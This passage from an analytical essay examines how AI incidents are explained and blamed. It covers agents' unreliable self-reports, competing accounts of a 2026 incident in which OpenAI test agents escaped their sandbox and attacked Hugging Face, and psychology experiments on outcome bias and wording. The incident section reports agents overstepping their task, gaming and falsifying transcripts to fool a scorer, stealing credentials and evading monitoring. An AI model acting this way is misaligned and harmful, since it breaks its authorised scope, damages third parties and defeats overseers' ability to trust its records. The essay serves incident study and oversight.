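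In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents' judgments of their own responsibility match their behaviour. They paired 800 agents, all built on one model, in a game where going further for food brought a larger reward and a greater risk from a predator. After each round, both agents divided the credit or blame between them. People who had played the same game and gave more weight to their partner's interests also judged their own role less self-servingly (a correlation of −0.25). This link was weaker among the agents (−0.15), and it nearly disappeared when the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were (−0.04).

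Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports to oversee AI agents. Their result is a weaker guide to the Replit case than Hao's, because a share of blame is not an explanation and the link was modest even in people. But it is still a reason for caution about the 95 out of 100, since a high score for blame may reflect nothing about how the agent acted or would act next time.

### When a reviewer can use these answers

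An AI system's answers can contain true details that would otherwise take hours to find. The Replit agent named a command, a project file and the instruction it had broken. An engineer with access to the logs could check them for the command within minutes, and the answer would have been useful even if it had turned out to be wrong.

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a better order of work, used after a different deletion. The investigators started with the database. They counted the rows in every important table to see what was missing, and used the database's internal catalogue to work out what had happened. Their key evidence was the transcript of the agent's session, which they had an AI tool review. Such a tool can also make mistakes, but a person can check each of its claims against the transcript line it cites.

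Reviewers can therefore use an agent's answer to decide where to look, and accept its statements about its actions once the record confirms them. They should treat a stated motive as a hypothesis to test in a rerun, and leave it out of the findings if no rerun is possible. If the agent says something can't be done, such as restoring a database, somebody should try it or ask the supplier before acting on the answer.

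Reviewers should also ask questions whose answers they can check, such as "List the commands you ran, in order, with their output," rather than "Why did you betray my trust?" They should save the conversation before they ask anything, and publish their questions along with any answers they quote. A report can accurately say "asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked," but "the agent panicked" presents the agent's answer as a finding.

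An AI system's answer is good evidence of what the user was told, even if the answer is false. The agent's claim about the restore reveals little about its motives, but it is part of the incident because a customer who believed it could have abandoned data that was still there.

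## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: competing accounts of one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do it. Roughly 700 agents took part, and OpenAI found out about the attack a week after it ended.

The Replit agent explained itself only after the deletion, and its log is not public. In this incident, outside investigators could study about 1,300 transcripts, with the reasoning traces that the agents wrote during the attack. The main events are no longer in doubt, but some people still describe the incident as AI going rogue, others as cheating on a test, and others as a company failing to act on warnings.

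### The sequence of events

Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened in the company's systems and how its staff responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

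The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. An automatic scorer then checks the result. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared internal store, and they discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

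About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving each other messages in the software store. | |
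| Around 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. | A team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator access to the store. | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocks the store out of service. | Responders discover the takeover and shut the store down. |
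| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brings a rebuilt store online and restarts its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. | |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. | |
| 11–12 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and spread through Hugging Face's systems. Many stop running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for unknown reasons. | |
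| 13 July | The remaining agents lose their access. | Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces the break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the runs. It then connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public. |

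According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

### The first public accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". This was correct, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the breach as a shift towards "AI-led operations". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined "whether the attackers relied on" a hosted model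 or one that anyone can download. The word "attackers" suggests that people had picked a target and sent agents after it. No one had, but readers had little reason to suspect that before 21 July.

On that day OpenAI (2026) published a statement titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who saw only the title could easily miss that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), was much clearer about the cause, although it mentioned one model when two were involved.

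Other journalists went further, including Fatimah (2026), whose title, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI. The statement she quoted from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned only "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", and OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its technical report. The word suggests that the models turned against their developer. Readers would need evidence about the models' motives to know whether they did, and little was public in July.

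Both companies also drew lessons that suited them. Axios quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying the incident proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models openly. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first. Either may be right, but one break-in is weak evidence for such general conclusions.

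The transcripts show that the agents organised the attack themselves. OpenAI also admitted to missing warnings, which it would have had little reason to do if the story were publicity. It is still reasonable to distrust the word "rogue", because the rogue-AI story makes a model sound powerful and draws attention away from the company that failed to contain it.

Some writers accepted the facts but objected to the dramatic framing. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", tried to separate what the models did, what the system around them permitted and what Hugging Face had confirmed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the lasting lessons "are older than the headline", namely to isolate whatever runs code and closely monitor credentials.

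Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, AI executives were demanding more detail. One question it quoted, "How did it rationalize its behavior?", assumes a single model that knew it needed an excuse. OpenAI promised a full technical report, and on 29 July it added seven points to its statement, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report.

The table below compares the main accounts. The last row is the version that a critic could assemble from OpenAI's own admissions.

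| Account | Where it starts | Main actor | Motive | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | The break-in | An autonomous AI agent system | Not yet known | Hugging Face's own investigation | Whose agents they were |
| OpenAI, 21 July | A model evaluation | OpenAI's models | Soon retold as getting the test solutions | OpenAI's first findings | Much of the detail, which OpenAI promised for later |
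| OpenAI, technical report, 26 August | July in the introduction, April in the list of events | The agents | Finding the solutions | Logs, transcripts and training runs | Why staff let the June run continue |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | 7 July, for nearly all the evidence | A large group of cooperating agents | Learning how the scorer worked | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | How training produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI responded |
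| The incident as an operational failure | Late May | OpenAI's staff and systems | None needed | OpenAI's admissions | What the agents knew about the rules |

### Whether the agents wanted the answers

The early story was that the agents broke in to steal the test answers. *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), a post on the personal blog Notes by Lex, said the day after OpenAI's statement that the models had decided to break into the database and "literally get the test solutions". This story is easy to believe because people also cheat on tests by stealing the answers.

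Wijk and colleagues concluded that this was not the main motive. They used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents from the busiest hour gave in their reasoning traces when they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons. Information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other agents' attempts were a reason for 89. The AI model classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

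These percentages are rough. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and their AI analysts had made mistakes elsewhere. The investigators also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them.

The order of events supports their conclusion without relying on the labels. Two days before the attack, and within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. A stolen list of flags would have been useless to them. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked because they needed to make it look as if they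 had earned their flags.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer read their transcripts, and hundreds of them attacked another company largely to get round this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

Yet on the same day, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It also said the models had tried to steal a task's solution from Hugging Face. This is a disagreement about a fact. Some of the agents' behaviour fits OpenAI's version, since they downloaded private data from CyberGym, a similar set of hacking tasks. But agents looking for clues about the scorer would have wanted those files too. OpenAI did not explain why agents that could already produce any flag would go to such lengths to find solutions, especially since many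 of them were confident that their task had none.

Investigators could help settle why the agents attacked Hugging Face by rerunning the test with new agents and telling them that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submit their flags without attacking other companies, the scorer was the reason for the attack. If they still attack Hugging Face, they probably wanted something else. But OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, and investigators would learn little from GPT-5.6 Sol alone about the 95% of agents that ran on the research model.

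Agents are cheating under either motive, but the fixes differ. A developer can hide the answers better if agents are stealing them, but if agents attack whatever they think is judging them, the developer also has to protect the scorer and question what the scores mean. This is a more serious problem for a company that uses such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### What the agents knew about the rules

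The agents did not follow their instructions. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made it clear that an agent could use only one specified flaw in its target program and would fail if it used another method. Someone who hears only that ExploitGym asks agents to hack might wrongly conclude that they were following instructions.

The agents also recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning trace, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators looked for statements like these in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

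Some agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had supplied the stolen credentials but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered this to be manipulating a real person. None of the agents told a human what was happening, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered doing so.

These traces are better evidence than the Replit agent's explanation, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do, and nobody was asking them leading questions. The traces still do not prove what caused the behaviour. The 700 agents were also copies of two models and were reading the same message board, so their traces are not independent evidence. Saying that "700 agents decided to attack" makes their agreement sound more remarkable than it was.

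The idea that the agents were following orders is partly true, but the orders came from other agents. A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments, which new agents may have taken for instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they went along so readily. The investigators were not asked to look into that.

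Impossible tasks also played a part. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI gave a lower figure of 22%, based on the 198 of 898 tasks for which no model had produced a correct answer. The figures could both be right, because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so an agent that got the flag in a forbidden way would count as having solved an impossible task.

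Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that agents started looking for other agents and for ways to cheat because they were stuck. But being stuck did not give them permission to attack another company. They could have reported that the task was impossible, or failed it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

An account that starts on 8 July describes agents discovering an unknown weakness and escaping, while one that starts in late May describes a company that saw several signs of the same behaviour over almost eight weeks before it permanently stopped the tests.

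The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders knew which evaluation was responsible and had found that its agents were using the software store to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI reported, without giving a reason, that on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. When the store failed a week later, the existence and significance of the message board were "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. As at Cruise, some employees had information that the people making decisions either did not receive or did not take in.

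Hindsight bias makes it easy to be unfair to the staff. At the time, the June alert may have looked like one more test agent misusing a tool. OpenAI also had some grounds for restarting on 7 July, because it had rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and removed the shared password. The agents got out again through a different weakness that nobody had known about.

Some criticism does not depend on hindsight. By 5 July, responders had evidence that test agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and created a user account for themselves on it. Responders fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the repair did not address the agents' tendency to look for another. Agents regained internet access shortly after midnight on 8 July.

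OpenAI's conduct in the week after the attack is also hard to excuse. It did not notice that its agents had been inside Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had published an announcement, and even then it first got in touch as a worried customer. OpenAI later wrote only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, monitoring could have caught the problem, although OpenAI was assessing its own system on an incident it already understood.

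The wording of OpenAI's report softens this part of the story. One heading states that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", although the following pages describe how agents got out of it. The report uses active verbs for the agents, which "exploited", "compromised" and "escalated", but says of the message board only that its significance was not apparent. None of this is false, and OpenAI did include the damaging dates. A reader of the whole report can work out the operational failures, but someone who reads only the introduction will mostly remember what the agents did.

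### Where the reports disagree, and where they only differ in emphasis

Apart from motive, the most important factual conflict concerns the transcripts. The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

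The two statements could be compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report makes this clear. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, but an earlier search for deception missed them. The investigators found them only on their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts.

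If an AI system can alter its own record, reviewers need a second record that the system could not have reached. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something similar when they identified the attacker by matching credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files with ones that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

In the traces that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed changing their transcripts always wanted to trick the automatic scorer. The statement "The agents falsified their logs" is true but could mislead, because many readers would take it to mean that the agents were hiding the attack from people. Agents did make a few attempts to mislead people, such as giving a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the investigators warn that their scans could have missed others.

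The accounts also differ on how many exposed Hugging Face credentials the agents found on 10 July. OpenAI counted 14, while the investigators mention two working ones. This is a smaller conflict and doesn't affect anything important.

Many of the other differences are about emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stressed that an internal research model had primarily driven the attack. This is accurate and also convenient for a company whose customers use GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that protect the public version, also took part. One ran code on Hugging Face's systems, and others copied private data.

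In that post, OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In the technical report, published the same day, it called them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The first description suggests that the models departed from their tasks, while the second suggests that they pursued them too eagerly. The agents were trying to pass, but by the time of the attack most of those on the message board had given up on solving their tasks the way the test required.

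People also disagree about how new the attack was. Fortune's reporter (2026) compared Hugging Face's longer report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel", and OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. SANS Internet Storm Center saw known techniques carried out at an unfamiliar speed. These views are compatible. A security team may need to know that old precautions would have helped, while someone deciding how to train the next model needs to know that hundreds of agents organised themselves.

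OpenAI's claim that the incident was "an outlier scenario" is more doubtful, because although the attack was unusual, the conditions for it were not. OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But its report shows that agents had been leaving messages since May, and that the company cannot ensure that every training task is solvable. Several of its researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models tended to set up message boards wherever they could.

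### Choice and failure to prevent

"The agents chose to attack" and "OpenAI failed to prevent it" can both be true. The first is about the immediate cause and the second is about contributing factors, and good evidence supports both. They seem to compete because many readers treat blame as a fixed amount, so blaming the agents more means blaming the company less.

The word "chose" needs some care. The agents kept working towards a result when something blocked them, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few of them acted differently. This is enough to say they had intent, in the sense that their behaviour adapted to obstacles. It doesn't show that any of them had a human-like will, and neither do vivid phrases from the traces such as "OH MY GOD!"

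This attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept its hacking evaluations paused on 7 July, because these agents would not have been running on 11 July. It also would not have happened if the agents had respected the limits of their task after the evaluations restarted. So neither OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations nor the agents' conduct excuses the other.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the next incident. If the set-up was mostly to blame, the same models should behave well under better conditions. OpenAI has some evidence for this. In a new test, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself and they were preliminary, and an instruction that works in a test may not work on an agent that has been stuck for days.

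If the models' own tendencies were to blame, the problem could recur in other settings. OpenAI also found evidence of such tendencies. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent gave itself extra privileges on a computer to finish a task it could not complete with the tools provided, and it got credit for the result.

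OpenAI's training had encouraged the kind of choice the agents made, so it is harder to separate their choice from the company's conduct. Anyone who calls the incident an operational failure should therefore count training as part of operations. Blaming the agents still leaves the question of where their habits came from.

OpenAI plans to address both the models' behaviour and its own controls. It has promised to discourage this behaviour in training, restrict network access and require staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

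## Experiments on how outcome and wording change judgments of blame

The accounts of the OpenAI attack differed in starting point, verbs, motive and evidence, so nobody can tell from them how much any one difference affected readers. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing about an account, keep the rest the same, and compare the judgments of people who read different versions. Psychologists have done this with the outcome of an incident and with the grammar of its description. Most of the incidents they used involve people rather than AI systems.

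### Hospital incidents with three possible outcomes

Hospital investigations often end with advice to retrain staff or remind them of the rules, rather than with changes to equipment or procedures. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested whether outcome bias might be part of the reason. They wrote three fictitious incidents based on real ones, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each came with investigation findings, including the contributing factors. Every reader saw the same events and findings, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm, and death.

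Each of the 212 participants read all three incidents, each with a different outcome. One person might read that the fall was harmless and the dose fatal, while another read the reverse. Because every incident appeared with every outcome across participants, the researchers could separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the story.

After each incident, participants rated how responsible the staff were for causing it, how avoidable it was, and how important it was to investigate. They also chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

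| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Participants choosing a punitive recommendation | 40 of 212 | 41 of 212 | 62 of 212 |

Participants rated responsibility 0.26 points higher when the patient died than when there was no or low harm (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41). This is a small difference, about the same as one participant in four moving up by a single point. The rise in punitive choices, from 19% of participants to 29%, looks more serious, and it appeared only when the patient died. Participants chose about as many changes to the system after a death as after a harmless incident, so they mostly added punishment to their other recommendations.

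Participants gave staff more of the responsibility for the fatal incidents, even though they did not rate those incidents as more avoidable. Believing that the fatal incidents were easier to prevent would have been a reason to hold staff more responsible for them.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety reduced outcome bias without removing it, but the evidence for the reduction is thin. Experts held staff less responsible overall, with average ratings of 2.82 for experts with a clinical background and 2.66 for those without, compared with 3.39 for healthcare staff and 3.67 for the public. These lower averages don't show that the outcome affected experts' judgments less, and the article reports no direct test of that. Six of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation after a harmless incident and ten did after a death, a rise of about ten percentage points that is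 similar to the public's rise from 25% to 34%. With so few experts, a change of four people could also be due to chance.

The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Twitter/X, so the sample may not resemble the wider public or professional incident investigators. Participants also worked alone and judged short stories, whereas teams often investigate the most serious real cases. People who had been victims of a safety incident, or whose close relatives had, rated staff responsibility 0.50 points higher than people with no such experience, about twice the effect of a death in the story.

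Lea and colleagues argue that small effects can add up, because the outcome may influence the decision to investigate, then the judgment of staff, and then the recommendations. This is plausible, but they did not follow a whole investigation to check.

### The original experiments on hindsight and outcome

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published one of the founding demonstrations of hindsight bias. He gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it.

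Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied outcome bias in 1988. They asked participants to judge decisions, many of them medical, and told them what information the decision-maker had and how things turned out. Participants rated the same decision as better when it ended well. Aiyer and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 2023 and found the effect again.

The two biases need different tests. A test for hindsight bias needs a comparison group that does not know the outcome, as Fischhoff had. Lea and colleagues had no such group, because all their participants knew that something had gone wrong and had read why. The high avoidability ratings could come from hindsight, or the incidents may simply have been avoidable. The study is closer to Baron and Hershey's, since everyone had the same information about what staff did and only the ending varied.

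A reviewer who corrects for hindsight bias can still show outcome bias. For example, a reviewer of the OpenAI attack could allow for hindsight about the June alert and still judge the on-call staff more harshly than they would have if the agents had never left OpenAI's network.

### When a bad outcome is evidence

One objection to calling all this bias is that a bad outcome can reveal how dangerous a decision was. People rarely know the risks of a new technology in advance, and ignoring a failure when estimating them would be foolish.

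Suppose a firm is 90% confident that its AI agent destroys something valuable in one job out of 1,000, but allows a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 20. On its first job, the agent destroys something valuable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is the more dangerous kind is now

(0.10 × 1/20) ÷ (0.10 × 1/20 + 0.90 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.85.

The firm should raise its estimate from 10% to about 85%, and it would be right to withdraw the agent's access. The failure is evidence about the question the firm has to answer, so this change involves no bias.

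The reviewer would be wrong to judge the engineer who approved the first job by the same 85%, because she had only the 10% to go on. The reviewer should ask whether 10% was a sensible estimate then and whether the job was worth the risk. The failure might show that she overlooked a warning in the record, but then the reviewer should fault her for overlooking the warning rather than for the failure.

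It is also a mistake to judge an agent more reckless because its action happened to cause more damage. In the invented example where an agent deletes old_scans, it would have run the same command if the folder had held duplicates. The fact that customers lost their only copies shows how much was at stake, but almost nothing more about how the agent treats locks.

A single outcome also matters less when there is plenty of other evidence. If the firm had reliable logs from 100,000 similar jobs, one more failure would barely change the estimate. Reviewers often lack such figures because people investigate the jobs that go wrong and seldom count the ones that go well.

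In Lea's experiment, only chance separated a harmless incident from a fatal one. Participants might still have suspected that a fatal wrong dose was larger, and blamed staff more for that reason. The experiment can't rule this out, though participants who suspected a worse mistake would probably also have called it more avoidable.

Lea and colleagues point out that the opportunity to learn was the same whatever happened to the patient. A hospital may have other good reasons to prioritise a death, such as its obligations to the family. But an organisation that investigates only serious harm will miss early warnings like OpenAI's June alert.

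Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, but that the public's blame of them can still help investigators find out what failed. For example, someone who complains that they could not overrule the system may be pointing to a loss of human control, and someone who says they do not know how it works may be pointing to a lack of transparency.

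This opinion article includes no test of whether such complaints lead investigators to the right fault. A specific complaint is useful because a reviewer can check it. The strength of public anger is a poorer guide, since it may depend on how bad the outcome was and how reporters described it.

### Agentive wording in accounts of accidents

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether agentive wording increases blame. They gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. The agentive version used the wording "she toppled the candle", and the other used "the candle toppled". The other verbs describing the accident changed in the same way, and the rest of the story stayed the same.

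Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 versus 4.01 on a seven-point scale). They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage ($935 versus $689 on average).

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The panel's rating had a larger effect than the wording, raising the average payment from $426 at the lowest rating to $974 at the highest, but the wording still made a difference of $153. A reader may therefore accept an official finding about blame and still set a harsher penalty because of the verbs in the account.

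Fausey and Boroditsky's third experiment used an event most people already knew. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television when part of her costume came off. The 589 online participants read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some also watched a six-second video of the moment, before or after reading.

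Participants who read the agentive version assigned Timberlake 38.8% of the blame and proposed a fine of about $89,000, compared with 30.5% and about $58,000 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that the video weakened the effect. Cruise's staff had expected a video to show what happened without any explanation, but in this experiment the wording still influenced people who saw the event.

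The two versions arguably do not state quite the same facts. "The candle toppled" leaves open who or what knocked it over, so readers of "she toppled the candle" have slightly more reason to blame Mrs. Smith. The difference is small, though, because nothing else in the story could plausibly have knocked over the candle, and the people who watched the video could see what Timberlake did.

The experiments also did not test the passive voice. The passive "the candle was toppled" implies that somebody toppled it, but "the candle toppled" can describe something that happened by itself. A notice that "files were deleted" is passive, so the dollar figures for Mrs. Smith do not measure how much such a notice would reduce blame.

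Outside the laboratory, Fausey and Boroditsky searched the court records of London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases with the phrase "burned it" and 57% with "it burned". The rates were 76% for "broke it" and 70% for "it broke". These figures cannot show that the wording affected the verdicts, because witnesses may have said "burned it" or "broke it" more often when the defendant was clearly guilty.

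### Whether the wording effect holds up

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two experiments in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, using methods they had committed to in advance. They confirmed the original results with English-speaking Americans. Among Croatian students reading a translation, wording had a smaller effect on blame and no clear effect on financial liability.

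*Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis written in Croatian, reports the sizes of these effects. For blame, the gap between the two versions was 0.58 standard deviations in English and 0.18 in Croatian. One explanation the thesis discusses is that local custom may make Croatians less likely to expect a restaurant guest to pay for accidental damage, even if they think she was to blame.

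Posavec then wrote agentive and non-agentive versions of 13 new accidents and gave them to 462 Croatian speakers. Wording affected blame in four of the accidents and punishment in none, so the effect is evidently not automatic. But because the thesis used only Croatian, it does not show whether the weak results came from the language or from the choice of accidents. Much of the evidence for the effect in English also comes from one story about a candle. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found that wording affected American undergraduates' judgments of both blame and money, though their title suggests that they used much the same story.

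Differences between languages can matter in practice. Posavec recounts a police interview in which a suspect used a Spanish construction meaning that he had accidentally dropped someone he was carrying on the stairs. The interpreter's English version left out that it was an accident, and the officer took the statement as an admission of guilt. The thesis also cites a warning about US Forest Service guidance that told fire investigators to describe causes with active verbs. Active verbs make a report clearer, but they also favour causes that involve a person.

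Loaded nouns have less predictable effects. Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, gave 306 people a factual summary of the 1921 attack by white residents on the Black community of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The summary called it a riot, a massacre or an event. The researchers expected "massacre" to reduce blame for Black residents and increase it for white residents.

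Calling the violence a "massacre" rather than a "riot" made no significant difference to ratings of white residents. "Massacre" slightly raised negative ratings of Black residents among people who had not heard of the violence before, while "riot" did so among people who had. Prior knowledge had a more consistent effect than the label, as people who already knew about the violence generally held white residents more responsible. A critic who calls an AI incident an "attack" therefore cannot be sure whether the word will change readers' judgments, or in which direction.

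### How people divide causation between an AI system and its user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a story in which someone loses money because an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each actor from 0 to 100 on separate measures, including how far it caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

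The researchers varied who set the goal and who chose the means. In one version, a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI also set the goal because it reasoned that money would increase its influence. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table gives rounded averages. For the swapped roles, the figures in the paper's text and table differ by up to about two points.

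| Who decided what | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

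Participants' judgments depended most on who chose to hack. When the AI made that choice, having a power-seeking goal of its own did not significantly change how causal they thought it was. Participants also blamed people more than AI systems for the same act. A person who was asked for money and chose hacking got a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same.

Carro and Lagnado next added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company skipped the tests. Participants rated the company about the same in both versions and considered it a major cause. Adding the company lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

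This complicates the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to divide. In these stories, blaming the company seemed to reduce blame on the other human actor but not on the machine. If the pattern holds for real incidents, an account that leaves out the developer will mainly make the user look worse. A company that emphasises its AI system's choices may protect itself less than it hopes, because readers can blame both the company and the system.

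The last experiment comes closest to a pure test of framing. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal score was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was described as a single system. The technical description halved the user's apparent contribution, even though the user's actions were the same. However, the two groups were recruited in separate rounds, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the participants.

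All these stories specify who decided what, which people often dispute after a real incident. The results show how readers judge an account they accept, but not which of several competing accounts they will accept.

More serious harm may also increase blame for people more than for machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, of harmful decisions by AI systems. When a decision seemed more harmful or less fair, participants blamed the designers and users more, but blamed the AI about the same. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Outcome bias in an AI incident might therefore mostly affect judgments of the engineers, though the studies were not designed to compare identical decisions whose outcomes differed only by luck.

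### Human-like descriptions of an AI failure

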